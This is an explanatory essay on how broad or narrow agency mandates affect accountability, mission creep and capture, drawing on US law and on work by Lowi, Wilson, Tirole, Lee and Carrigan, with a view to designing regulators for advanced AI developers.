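# Broad and narrow agency mandates: accountability, mission creep and capture, and what they mean for AI oversight bodies

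## What an agency mandate is and how it can be broad or narrow

An agency mandate is the set of purposes, duties and powers that a law, or sometimes an executive decision, gives to a public body such as a food inspectorate, bank supervisor or nuclear regulator. A broad mandate may state a general duty, such as protecting the public from unreasonable risk. A narrow one may list the hazards the agency must deal with and the steps it must take, leaving other hazards to another agency or to nobody. Legislatures face this choice as they design bodies to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models.

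The choice between a broad and a narrow mandate combines at least four separate choices, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as one.

### Why legislatures delegate

A legislature delegates when it hands decisions to an agency, with more or less discretion. It passes a statute that names the agency, states an aim and sets limits. The agency gathers evidence, writes detailed rules and enforces them. If someone sues, a court decides whether the agency stayed within the statute. If legislators dislike the result, they can amend the law or cut the agency's budget.

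A legislature could write more of the rules itself than it often does. Bull (2025) examined how detailed the statutes behind major US regulations from two separate years were. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which published the study and is critical of delegation, reports that Congress gave sufficient detail in more than half of its delegations. But Bull concedes that Congress almost never sets standards that depend on technical fact-finding. A statute would probably not set the permitted concentration of lead in drinking water at 15 micrograms per litre, for example, because that number depends on toxicology and on what water systems can achieve, and it may need to change when the evidence does.

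Another reason is the volume of work. In *Mistretta v. United States*, a 1989 case about a commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for federal judges, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress cannot do its job without delegating "under broad general directives". The Court wrote that working out proportionate penalties for hundreds of crimes was an "intricate, labor-intensive task" well suited to an expert body.

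American constitutional law sets a loose limit on delegation by requiring Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025) restates the test, under which Congress must make clear the general policy the agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Congress must give more guidance when the agency's decisions will affect the whole economy than when they settle a small technical point, such as what counts as a country grain elevator. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), notes that the Court has struck down statutes for failing the test only twice, both times in 1935.

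A vague statute can therefore survive in court, but it may give the agency less power than it once would have. US courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Keane (2026), who favours stricter limits on delegation, explains that courts can no longer treat ambiguity alone as an implied grant of power, but must respect a statute in which Congress directs the agency to define a term. Legislators who want an agency to define a vague phrase would be wise to say so in the statute.

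### Four kinds of breadth

Lawyers argue most about breadth of wording. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must act against any chemical that presents "an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". This standard is vague, so the agency has to decide how much risk is unreasonable for each substance, without considering cost. Yet in the same section Congress was exact about the workload. The EPA had 180 days from June 22, 2016 to get evaluations of 10 chemicals under way, and three and a half years to have at least 20 high-priority substances under evaluation. It must finish each evaluation within three years, with one possible extension of up to six months.

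Precise wording also may do little to limit an agency. In the 2025 case, the challengers wanted Congress to set a numeric limit on how much the Federal Communications Commission could raise from telephone companies. The Supreme Court replied, using a hypothetical from oral argument, that a law letting the agency demand up to $5 trillion would contain a number but limit nothing. The actual statute required the agency to collect what was "sufficient" for certain subsidies. The Court read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum, because Congress had also described who should benefit and which services could qualify.

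The number of hazards a mandate covers is separate from how openly it is worded. The US nuclear regulator's mandate covers the dangers of one technology, but its wording is very open. Before the regulator licenses a reactor to operate, it must find that the plant will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", a phrase from the U.S. Code's section on *License applications*. The Supreme Court held in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* that this must be a positive finding, but the statute does not define "adequate protection", as the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The number of hazards also depends partly on how one groups them. The EPA's chemicals programme, for example, can be counted as covering one kind of thing or a very large number of substances.

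The number of industries a mandate covers can vary independently of the number of hazards it covers. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how regulators are organised, contrasts agencies built around a problem with agencies built around an industry. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with one problem, hazardous products, wherever in the economy it arises. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority was set up to oversee a single industry, offshore oil and gas.

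Finally, a legislature can create a multiple-purpose regulator, an agency that regulates an industry and also has a separate non-regulatory job, such as promoting the industry or collecting revenue from it. The classic American case is the Atomic Energy Commission, which held the main responsibility for nuclear safety until 1975. It also developed and tested nuclear weapons and encouraged civilian nuclear power. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), a history of the agency's early regulation, traces its efforts to protect the public without rules so strict that they would hold back the industry's growth. Congress had encouraged this restraint. In 1954 it instructed the Commission, when licensing research and development reactors, to impose "the minimum amount of such regulations" that would let it meet its safety and security obligations (quoted in *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio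 & Mach. Workers v. United States*, D.C. Cir. 1960).

An agency with only one job can still have competing aims. In a policy clause of the same chemicals law in the U.S. Code, Congress directed the EPA to control chemical risks without unduly impeding technological innovation. Both aims are part of the EPA's duty to regulate, and the agency has no separate staff whose task is to help the chemical industry grow.

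Three agencies side by side show how little one kind of breadth reveals about the others.

| Agency | Wording of the main standard | Hazards | Industries | Separate non-regulatory job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1954–1975 | Vague | Those of one technology | One | Weapons work; encouraging nuclear power |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since 1975 | Vague | Those of one technology | One | None of comparable weight |
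| EPA, under the chemicals law | Vague, with precise tasks and deadlines | Many substances | Many | None under that law |

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the safety work in 1975, it applied the same "adequate protection" standard and regulated the same industry. The mandate became much narrower in one respect but otherwise hardly changed.

### Goal ambiguity, and evidence that travels too far

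Breadth matters inside an agency because it leaves questions for the staff to answer. Goal ambiguity is the extent to which people can read an agency's stated goals differently, whether about what it should do, in what order, or how to judge its success. Chun and Rainey, whose work Jung (2009) builds on, measured four kinds of it across 115 US agencies. Carrigan and Poole trace goal ambiguity to two sources. Open-ended laws leave officials unsure what legislators meant, and multiple goals leave them unsure which comes first, especially when progress on one goal undoes another. The former US Immigration and Naturalization Service had to find and remove people who were in the country illegally while easing the entry of foreign farm workers. Neither task was especially obscure, but the two conflicted, and research on the agency linked such conflicts to low morale.

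Listing an agency's duties therefore doesn't always remove ambiguity. If a legislature replaces one vague duty with thirty exact ones, the agency will mostly know what each duty means but may be quite unsure which ones to prioritize in its budget.

Most of the evidence Carrigan and Poole review on agency design concerns regulators with an added non-regulatory job, as they acknowledge. They think its lessons extend to agencies that run several regulatory programmes, such as the EPA with its separate duties over air, water and solid waste, but they call the evidence for this relatively limited. One of their main pieces of evidence is Carrigan's finding that US regulators which also run non-regulatory programmes do worse, on average, at achieving their goals than agencies that mainly regulate or agencies that barely regulate. That finding is about combining functions, so it isn't a reason to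 replace a broad standard like "unreasonable risk" with a list of named hazards.

A judge who upholds a vague statute decides that Congress may leave a choice to an agency. The ruling is not evidence of whether the agency will choose well, though people may read it that way.

### Four tests of a mandate

An agency's performance is measurable if an outsider can tell whether it does its job well. Central banks' performance is easy to measure, as Carrigan and Poole point out, because they aim at outcomes that statisticians already publish, namely inflation and, to a lesser extent, unemployment. Most regulators lack such ready-made measures. Comparing agencies is even harder because, as Jung notes, they pursue different goals, many of which are hard to measure.

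Legislative oversight is the ability of elected representatives to find out what an agency does and to change it. Their tools include budgets, the approval of senior appointments and rules of procedure. All of these depend on information, and a committee that cannot tell what an agency was supposed to do last year will struggle to judge whether the agency did it.

Mission creep is the growth of an agency's work beyond its original purposes. Either politicians or the agency itself can start it. Congress created what became the Social Security Administration to pay benefits and later gave it the job of evaluating disability claims, which forced staff to be much more adversarial towards applicants. Around 1900, Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist of the US Department of Agriculture, gathered evidence of harmful adulterants in food and medicine and built a public movement around it. This led to the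 Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which gave the department broad new authority and eventually led to the Food and Drug Administration. Few people now regret that expansion, so mission creep is not necessarily bad.

Capture, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, occurs when an industry persistently steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, they argue, an accuser must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry benefits from a rule is not enough. They call capture weak when the public still gains something from the regulation, and strong when the public would be better off with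 no regulation or with a wholly new agency and policy.

Judging whether an agency has been captured requires an account of the public interest, and how clear that account is can depend on the wording of the agency's mandate. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one possible standard is the public interest as Congress has expressed it in statutes. An agency that stops inspecting reactors clearly departs from a statute that requires yearly inspections. But if the statute requires "adequate protection", the industry and its critics can each claim to be defending the statute.

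### When success is an accident that does not happen

All four tests are harder to apply when the agency exists to prevent rare disasters. A year without a reactor accident may reflect good regulation, careful operators or luck, and the accident record looks the same in each case.

Suppose an industry without an effective regulator has a one-in-thirty chance of disaster each year, and a good regulator halves that chance. The probability of ten years without a disaster is then about 71 percent without an effective regulator and about 85 percent with a good one. Ten years without a disaster are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under a good agency as under an ineffective one, so they are weak evidence that the agency works for a legislator deciding whether to renew its budget.

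Overseers tend to rely instead on what they can count, such as inspections carried out, rules issued or complaints resolved. But Carrigan and Poole describe research showing that staff drift towards work with observable results, especially when pay and promotion depend on it. They also recount Sharon Gilad's comparison of two bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis, the UK's Financial Services Authority and the Bank of Israel's supervision department. Both had to limit risky lending and protect customers from mistreatment, and both came under media and political pressure to concentrate on customers, whose grievances were far more visible. The Israeli supervisors resisted, but the British ones embraced the shift and neglected the riskiness of the banks, which left Britain more exposed when the crisis came. Until then, the ordinary record of events would not have shown that the British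 choice was a mistake.

After a disaster, observers often make the opposite mistake and infer the cause from the outcome. Carpenter and Moss complain that charges of capture multiply after every financial crisis or oil spill, usually on evidence that makes them plausible but falls well short of proof. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, many people blamed the dual role of the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated it. Carrigan later found that the revenue staff and the offshore regulators had worked in relative isolation from each other, under separate associate directors. Before the spill, reformers had wanted to bring the two groups closer together because they thought the separation made the agency bad at collecting revenue. The government still broke up the agency soon after the spill.

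## The case for a narrow, listed mandate

People who favour narrow mandates object to vague wording and too many tasks, which often occur together. In *The End of Liberalism*, first published in 1969, the political scientist Theodore Lowi (2009) blamed vague laws for handing much of American government to organised interests. James Q. Wilson (1989), also a political scientist, argued in *Bureaucracy* that agencies work best when their staff have clear and compatible tasks. A group of economists later built a model that helps explain why.

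These arguments don't all support the same law. A legislature could meet Lowi's objection by giving an agency a precise list of forty duties, but this would make the economists' problem worse. Taken together, the arguments support a list that is both precise and short.

### Vague laws and organised interests

In Lowi's account, the American state grew through delegation. An organised interest asks for a programme, and Congress accepts responsibility for it, then passes that responsibility to an agency. If the statute doesn't settle who should win when interests conflict, the agency has to decide. The agency also needs political allies, and the groups that wanted the programme are the obvious ones. It accommodates them repeatedly until it becomes their captive.

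Lowi's complaint was mainly about democracy. In *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* (2013), Wilson summarises it as a claim that popular control declines because an agency's relations with interest groups, rather than the public's choices, determine how officials use their discretion. Lowi's remedy was "juridical democracy", in which the legislature would stop delegating without standards and would settle the main questions in the law itself. Levine, in *on government versus governance, or the rule of law versus pragmatism*, connects this remedy to a view of government as deliberation about principles that ends in law. A listed mandate suits that view because legislators have to argue in public about which hazards to list.

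Suppose a statute requires an agency to prevent "unreasonable risk" from chemical plants. The plants' owners and their critics will both lobby the agency over what is reasonable, and the owners can probably afford to keep lobbying for longer. If the statute instead requires the agency to inspect every plant once a year and publish the results, the two sides have much less to bargain over.

In *Liberalism and Juridical Democracy, or What's Interesting About Interest Group Liberalism*, Spitzer (2013) thinks Lowi was largely right, despite flaws in his book. But Lowi's argument works only if organised interests have less influence over legislators than over officials. A trade association that can lobby an agency about the meaning of "unreasonable" can also lobby a legislative committee to leave its product off the list.

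Alesina and Tabellini (2008), in *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, studied which policy tasks should go to elected politicians and which to unelected officials. They favour officials where vested interests have large stakes in the outcome, nearly the opposite of what Lowi would recommend. They favour politicians where society's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or where compensating the losers is important. On these criteria, Lowi's case is stronger for decisions about who should bear a burden than for decisions that one industry's profits depend on.

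### Critical tasks and a sense of mission

Wilson was more interested in what happens inside an agency. He thought each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, the work its staff must do well for the agency to succeed. In *Socially Responsible Agencies*, the economist Jean Tirole (2023) draws practical advice from Wilson's book. An agency should avoid vague objectives, define its critical tasks and develop a sense of mission around them. It should mostly resist new tasks that differ from its core work, especially those that compete with that work. A clear mission also helps it hire specialists.

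Wilson's example of success was the US Social Security Administration. According to Tirole's *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), Wilson found that the goal of paying benefits on time and accurately, and the ethic of serving clients that grew up around it, worked well. A clerk with that goal can tell at the end of the day whether the work went well. According to Law & Liberty's account of Wilson's book, an agency with vague, overambitious or conflicting goals is unlikely even to identify its critical tasks.

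Overseers who cannot judge results tend to judge procedure instead. *Wilson on Bureaucracy* (2013) quotes Wilson's observation that police chiefs rarely lose their jobs because crime has risen, but can easily lose them if someone shows that officers beat a prisoner or ignored a call for help. Similarly, a controversial textbook can damage a school head's career more than falling reading scores. A sensible administrator in either job will therefore put a lot of effort into avoiding complaints. Some of that effort is worthwhile, such as preventing beatings, but it does little to reduce crime.

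Wilson's work is hard to cite in support of fixing agencies by redrafting their statutes. The US Forest Service's overall mission was vague when, from 1898, Gifford Pinchot used training and tight management to give it a clear mission of managing forests. It might otherwise have only studied forests and taught people about their uses. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) portrays Wilson as seeing good agencies as lucky accidents and doubting that anyone could improve them by design. In an earlier book on federal investigators, he insisted that reformers could not make an agency's work something to be "chosen, defined, revised, or discarded".

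Wilson also thought that a strong sense of mission leads staff to neglect whatever lies outside it. In a passage that Tirole quotes, he says that diplomats take little interest in embassy security, and that admirals who rose through aircraft carriers don't press for more minesweepers. A short list of duties would probably encourage this neglect. The harm is small if the neglected task is another agency's core work, but it can be serious if no other agency has the task.

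### How extra tasks weaken the reward for effort

Economists have tried to derive Wilson's pattern from officials' incentives. A company can pay its managers according to profit, but an agency's results are usually too hard to measure for that, and Tirole adds that nobody has decided how much each of its goals should count. Officials therefore work largely for their reputations, which affect their promotions and job prospects elsewhere. Economists call this motive career concerns.

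The standard model of career concerns comes from Bengt Holmström. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole generalised it in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (1999) and applied it to government agencies in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999).

In the simplest version, an official's result is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the official, knows how talented she is. Outsiders such as ministers and future employers see the result but not the effort. They subtract the effort they expect from someone in that post, and attribute part of what remains to talent and part to luck. Her later pay equals their estimate of her talent. If she slacks, she will look less talented than she is, so she works, even though outsiders already expect that effort and don't mistake it for talent.

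How hard the official works depends on how much of a good result outsiders credit to her talent. That share is the variance of talent divided by the combined variance of talent and luck. She works until the disutility of one more unit of effort equals this share, discounted because the reward comes later. If talent and luck vary equally, the share is 1/2, so effort that raises her result by ten points raises outsiders' estimate of her talent by five.

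If she has a second task that draws on the same talent, with its own equally variable luck, an extra unit of effort on one task improves only that task's result. The unchanged result on the other task makes outsiders suspect that the good one was luck, so they revise their estimate of her talent by less. The general condition for equilibrium in Part I then gives a reward of 1/3 per unit of effort. With n tasks the reward is 1/(n + 1), so with four tasks it is 1/5.

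These figures assume that outsiders see each result separately. In Part II, as Balmaceda (2011) describes it in *Job Design and Incentives*, outsiders see one combined measure of performance, which can become a noisier guide to talent as tasks are added. The figures are the same if outsiders see only the total, because the total of equally noisy results is as informative about talent as the separate results.

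The example depends on the tasks competing for the same time and energy. Suppose instead that work on one task doesn't make work on another more tiring, that the burden of effort on each task is half the square of that effort, and that the official doesn't discount the future. She would put 1/2 into a single task, 1/3 into each of two and 1/5 into each of four. Each task would get less effort, but her total effort would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 to 4/5. An agency that receives enough new staff with every new duty may be closer to this case, which would make the argument against extra duties much weaker.

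Results from models of formal pay are also mixed. Balmaceda cites work by Laux in which a firm benefits from combining tasks because it can then pay a worker less to work hard at each one. In a model by Itoh, combining two tasks is better when they compete only weakly for effort. Narrow jobs are usually better in Balmaceda's own model, but he considers the career-concerns explanation better suited to public agencies than to private firms. That seems right, since few regulators can pay large bonuses.

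### Fuzzy missions

A mission is fuzzy when outsiders don't know which task the agency has pursued. *The economics of career concerns, part II* concludes that fuzziness makes a lack of focus even more harmful. The problem arises when effort and talent multiply each other, so that a result reveals talent only if the official tried. The additive example cannot show this, because there an hour of work adds the same amount to the total whichever task it goes to.

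Tirole gives the example of a government lawyer who tries to win as many cases as possible. Because the lawyer ignores the economic quality of those cases, it reveals little about the lawyer's ability. If future employers understand this, they won't reward economic quality, so ignoring it doesn't hurt the lawyer's career.

A made-up example shows how much fuzziness can matter. Suppose each official works on one of two tasks and neglects the other. Half of all officials are talented, and a talented official succeeds 90 percent of the time at the task she works on. Untalented officials succeed half the time at either task, by luck, as do talented officials at the task they neglect.

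If outsiders know which task she chose, a success there raises their estimate of the chance that she is talented from 50 to 64 percent, and a failure lowers it to 17 percent, a difference of about 48 percentage points. If they don't know which task she chose and think either equally likely, their estimate stays at 50 percent when they see one success and one failure. On average, succeeding rather than failing at her chosen task now raises their estimate by only about 24 points, so she has half as much reason to care about her results, even though she has as much control over them as before.

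The same logic can produce several stable outcomes. Officials have a reason to work on a task if everyone expects them to, because success then reveals talent. If nobody expects them to, success reveals nothing about talent and they have no reason to try. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) attributes such results to cases where effort affects how much performance reveals about ability.

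A statute could help even if it carries no penalties. Tirole suggests that a law, a constitution or a charismatic boss can create a shared understanding of what an official is trying to do. By naming one task, a legislature tells both officials and outsiders which results outsiders will watch. But officials and outsiders may settle on the wrong task. In Tirole's example, universities select students on their mathematics grades, so students neglect Latin and their Latin grades are no longer very informative, even though the two subjects are equally difficult and equally valuable to society.

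### When results are hard to see

Tirole lists four conditions for career concerns to motivate government officials. The people who can reward the official must see her performance, and that performance must be informative about her ability in later jobs. She must also care enough about the future, and showing her talent must not be too burdensome. An official close to retirement may not care enough about her future career. One who expects promotion by seniority has little to gain from a better reputation, however clear the mandate is.

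Agencies that prevent rare disasters find visible performance the hardest condition to meet, because their records depend so much on luck. The table uses the formula from Part I to show how much this matters. It compares the reward per unit of effort when luck and talent have equal variance with the reward when the variance of luck is nine times larger.

| Number of tasks | Luck varies as much as talent | Luck has nine times the variance |
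|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/11 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/13 |

Cutting four tasks to one makes the reward two and a half times as large when results are fairly clear, but raises it by only 30 percent, from a very low level, when results are mostly luck. This seriously limits the model's use for safety regulators, because a narrower mandate increases effort least where results are hardest to interpret.

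Mixing clear and obscure tasks causes a different problem. Suppose an official has two tasks that draw equally on her talent, but the variance of luck is four times as high in one as in the other. If luck in the clearer task has the same variance as talent, the reputational reward per unit of effort is 4/9 in that task and 1/9 in the other. An official who cares only about reputation, and finds both tasks equally tiring, will put all her effort into the clearer one. *Career Concerns and Asymmetric Missions* (Nikolova, 2004) reaches a related conclusion in a two-task model, where more precise information can distort an official's effort and leave the employer worse off.

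Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, suggest separating tasks that are easy to measure from tasks that are hard to measure. If a factory pays a worker by the piece, the worker may neglect the machine, but this matters less if someone else maintains it. This is an argument for grouping regulators' duties by how easily outsiders can judge them. Even a short list of duties can mix the two kinds, as the British bank regulator's did before 2008.

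### Tirole's warnings about added missions

Tirole's 2023 paper applies these ideas to agencies that already have a job and face pressure to take on another. His main examples are proposals for central banks to fight climate change and for competition authorities to pursue wider social goals. He considers the goals worthy but objects to how governments would pursue them.

He worries that nobody will know who is responsible. If the environment ministry, the central bank, the competition authority and the courts all treat climate change as part of their work, voters cannot tell whom to blame when emissions rise. "All being accountable may mean that no-one is," he writes. Companies also have to guess how each body will define and weigh the same goal. Because the bodies have different tools, some will pursue the goal in needlessly expensive ways.

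A narrow mandate solves this problem only if other agencies' mandates don't overlap with it. Voters would be just as confused if five agencies had short lists that all included the same hazard, while giving one agency sole responsibility for the whole problem would make it fairly obvious whom to blame. Tirole has another reason to prefer separate agencies. He and Dewatripont argued in the paper *Advocates* that it may be better for each agency to champion one cause, even though a single agency could balance conflicting goals more easily. Someone then has to settle disagreements between the agencies, as a prime minister does between the economy ministry and a spending ministry.

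Tirole also warns of "mission substitution". An agency that gets a new task without new resources has to take staff and attention from its old one. He expects this especially when the new task matters to politicians who can influence the careers of the agency's leaders, who could then spend a disproportionate share of their time on it. Extra money would reduce this danger, but it wouldn't change what those politicians care about.

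Governments may also find an agency's new mission convenient. A government that doesn't want to tax carbon can tell voters that the central bank is dealing with the climate. Often the government's own failure to act created the demand for the agency to step in, and the agency's new duty gives the government another excuse not to act. Tirole finds it bizarre for a political system to refuse to price carbon and then ask its central bank to fight climate change.

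The last danger is to the agency's independence. Tirole credits independent central banks with controlling inflation better than their politically controlled predecessors, but thinks politicians can justify such independence only when an agency's powers are limited and elected government sets its broad aims. Once an agency decides how much one group should lose for another's benefit, politicians have a good reason to take back control. An explicit legal mandate would give the agency authority to make such decisions, but Tirole thinks it could still lose its independence by making them.

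These warnings are mostly about the number of missions, and they give less support to a closed list of hazards within a single mission. An agency with a broadly worded duty to prevent accidents at chemical plants could still avoid several of the problems Tirole describes, because it would have one core job and everyone would know who was responsible for it.

Tirole accepts that unforeseen events can justify an agency exceeding its powers. A central bank that faces a banking or sovereign debt crisis while politicians are deadlocked may be right to adopt policies that nobody planned for. He doesn't extend this excuse to climate change or inequality, because governments have long known about both. That argument works for familiar problems that politicians have chosen to neglect, but it is much less help with a hazard that appears after the legislature has written its list, when the agency may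 have to choose between breaking the law and waiting for an amendment.

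## The case for a broad mandate

Supporters of broad mandates often begin by arguing that legislators can't foresee every hazard, but most of their reasons would hold even if legislators could. Some want agencies to be free to act quickly. Others worry about duties outside an agency's main job, tasks that depend on the same information, or agencies that hear from only one industry. These reasons support different kinds of breadth, so a legislature can accept one and reject the rest.

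### Room to respond

James Landis chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, in the 1930s. In *The Administrative Process* (1938), he argued that industrial growth had given government new duties that its older methods could not handle. A court has to wait for someone to bring a case, and a legislature can't follow an industry from week to week. An expert commission can investigate a problem, write a rule, enforce it and revise it when companies find a way round it, but only if its statute leaves it enough discretion. According to vLex's encyclopedia entry *Landis, James M. (1899–1964)*, Landis thought agencies were unlikely to abuse their power and saw more danger in lethargic enforcement of the policies Congress had chosen.

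His successor as chairman, Douglas (1938), defended open wording in *Virtues of the Administrative Process*, saying that Congress would find it as hard to write exact formulas for modern finance as to fix one reasonable speed for a car in all conditions. Legislatures do set speed limits, but traffic codes commonly add a general duty to drive safely, because 50 miles an hour can be slow on a dry motorway and reckless on ice. Congress can likewise combine specific rules with open wording, as it did in the EPA's chemicals law.

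Both men defended discretion for a specialised agency. Congress let the SEC make rules "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors", a very open standard, but the agency's subject was securities. Landis also admired how efficiently commissions could focus on economic problems, and that focus is a reason to give an agency a narrow subject along with its broad discretion.

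Landis later lost confidence in the wise, impartial commission. According to Ritchie's *Reforming the Regulatory Process*, his time at the SEC largely sustained that ideal for him until he chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board and then represented a client before it. In a report for President-elect John F. Kennedy, Landis (1960) listed delays, costs, personnel and ethical conduct among the agencies' problems. Tighter statutes wouldn't cure most of these, but the delays weaken the claim that an agency with enough freedom will act quickly.

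An agency may also choose not to use the freedom it has. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, notes that the EPA insisted it had no authority over greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that it did.

### Duties outside the core mission

An agency and its critics can take a narrow view of its job even when its mandate is broadly worded. In 1935 Congress told the SEC to protect consumers as well as investors when it regulated utility holding companies, yet most commentators still treated investor protection as the agency's whole purpose. Lee, in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* (2016), calls this thinking the core mission model. It holds that each agency should have a narrow focus, that Congress should avoid giving it other duties, and that the agency should spend little on any it receives. Yet US statutes rarely identify which of an agency's duties are its core mission. Agencies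 can quietly rank their duties themselves, because courts generally don't review a decision to leave a rule unenforced.

Lee accepts that focus has benefits. To do a job well, an agency's staff must want to do it, know how, and be able to balance it against their other work. He calls the burden of meeting these conditions "intra-agency coordination costs" and expects them to be low when duties fit together. The career-concerns model gives a separate reason to expect more effort on each task when there are fewer tasks.

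The danger is that an agency will neglect the duties that don't fit. Lee describes the regulatory gap that opens when an agency neglects a duty Congress has given it. Another agency often can't fill that gap the way a rival firm might in a market, because an agency can use only the powers Congress has given it.

The US Forest Service was founded in 1905 and saw its job as the steady production of timber. Congress later added wildlife, recreation and grazing. In the 1970s biologists warned that logging threatened species that depended on old forests, such as the spotted owl. Lee, drawing on research by the law professor Eric Biber, shows that the agency was slow to gather information about these species. Loggers and environmentalists fought bitterly in public over the owl in the 1980s and 1990s, and Biber thinks better information might have averted or eased the dispute.

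Lee's other main case, bank regulation before the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, is more serious. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators had authority over consumer credit, but they were mainly concerned with the soundness of banks. Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, whom Lee cites, argued that this gave the regulators little motivation to protect borrowers. An official inquiry later blamed the Federal Reserve for a "pivotal failure to stem the flow of toxic mortgages".

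Supporters of narrow mandates can also cite both cases. Each agency had several duties and neglected one, much as Wilson would have predicted, and the obvious remedy is to give the neglected duty to an agency that will make it a priority. Britain's Financial Services Authority also had two duties before 2008, and it neglected the soundness of banks rather than the protection of their customers. Putting one duty first can work well, too. Carrigan and Poole describe research that credits the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's effective response to the savings and loan crisis largely to its decision to concentrate on keeping its deposit insurance fund solvent.

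### When to combine duties

Lee replies that moving a duty to another agency creates problems of its own. The two agencies may have to consult, bargain or fight where their work overlaps, which he calls interagency coordination costs. The second agency may also have to acquire knowledge and equipment that the first already has. Lee suggests giving a new duty to an existing agency, even one whose mission doesn't match it, if the extra trouble inside that agency would be less than the bargaining and duplication from using a separate one.

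This rule favours a focused agency when no other agency has much at stake. For example, Congress gave the SEC the task of writing new rules for the ballots shareholders use at company meetings. The SEC knew the subject, cared about shareholders and had no other agency to argue with. Lee points out that the Food and Drug Administration would have had none of these advantages.

A combined agency looks better when separate agencies would repeatedly come into conflict. After the Interior Department approved an offshore Exxon drilling platform, the EPA wanted stricter air-pollution standards than Interior, which was more concerned with developing oil and gas. The Justice Department sided with the EPA, but the Ninth Circuit sided with Interior in 1979. Congress gave the EPA the authority to set such standards in 1990. Agencies with compatible aims can share responsibilities much more easily. By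 one account that Lee cites, the EPA and the workplace safety regulator have managed their overlap quite efficiently.

Combining duties can also save the government from paying twice for the same skill. In 1977 Congress banned American companies from bribing foreign officials and gave the SEC responsibility for civil enforcement. The SEC objected that the work didn't fit its mission. But it already had experience of foreign investigations, and a Senate report warned that the Justice Department would have to duplicate that expertise if it enforced the ban alone. From the 2000s the SEC enforced the ban with growing enthusiasm, perhaps because large fines made it look tough. An agency can evidently come to value a duty it didn't want, though this took the SEC more than twenty years.

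Lee admits that nobody can put accurate dollar figures on these costs, so his rule is unlikely to settle a close case. It is more useful as a check on the claim that a separate agency will solve the problem. If the interests of borrowers and bank depositors conflict, they will still conflict after a second agency takes over one of them, but the dispute will be between two agencies instead of inside one.

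Lee's model is about how many duties an agency should have, including how many hazards it should handle. A legislature could accept the whole model and still define each duty precisely.

### Conflicting goals and connected tasks

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, points out that two goals can conflict even though the work behind them needs close coordination. His example is the Federal Reserve, which sets US monetary policy and also supervises banks. Raising interest rates may help control inflation but endanger a weak bank. At a congressional hearing in March 2010, critics argued that the Federal Reserve might be tempted to use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so hide its own supervisory mistakes.

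The two tasks nevertheless use some of the same information. Supporters of the existing arrangement said that close contact with banks gave the Federal Reserve data it could use in setting monetary policy and helped it make better decisions as lender of last resort, the body that makes emergency loans to banks. Such a lender has to tell a sound bank that has temporarily run out of cash from one whose assets are worth less than its debts. To do that, it needs to know what the bank has lent, to whom, and how likely the borrowers are to repay. The bank's supervisor has been studying those questions for years. A central bank without supervisors would have to get the answers from another agency, possibly over a weekend.

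In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve and created a vice chairman to raise the importance of the task. But it moved consumer protection to a new bureau, which is formally part of the Federal Reserve but has its own head and a single purpose. This may have separated tasks that help each other, since a loan that a borrower cannot afford is also a problem for the bank. Lee quotes a Senate committee report on the Act, which said there was significant evidence that consumer protection made banks safer.

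Carrigan sees a tradeoff between clear goals and coordinated tasks. In his formal model, as Lee describes it, an agency knows better than Congress which of its tasks is likely to succeed, but it can't be sure how much Congress values each result. If Congress divides the tasks between two agencies, it has to divide the budget in advance, without knowing where the money would do the most good.

Suppose the government can afford one extra team, which could work on either of two equally valuable tasks. Each year the team would have an 80 percent chance of success at one task and a 40 percent chance at the other, but only the people doing the work can tell which is which. If each task belongs to a separate agency and Congress has to assign the team in advance, its chance of success averages 60 percent. A combined agency can assign the team to the task with the 80 percent chance. But if confusion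 about priorities reduces that chance by a quarter, the combined agency does no better than the separate ones, and if the reduction is any larger, Congress would do better to split the agency.

This tradeoff helps explain why Carrigan opposes splitting some regulators that also have non-regulatory jobs, despite finding that such regulators do worse on average. Legislatures may tend to combine tasks that are hard to run separately. If so, the combined agencies' poor results partly reflect the difficulty of their work, and separate agencies might have done even worse.

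Agencies can, however, share information without merging. In 1996 Congress required the Federal Communications Commission to regulate harmful radiation from broadcasters. The agency lacked expertise in public health, so it relied heavily on data and analysis from the EPA and the FDA. Such borrowing is probably easiest when the information is technical and not urgent. It is much harder for a central bank that needs another agency's information during a banking panic.

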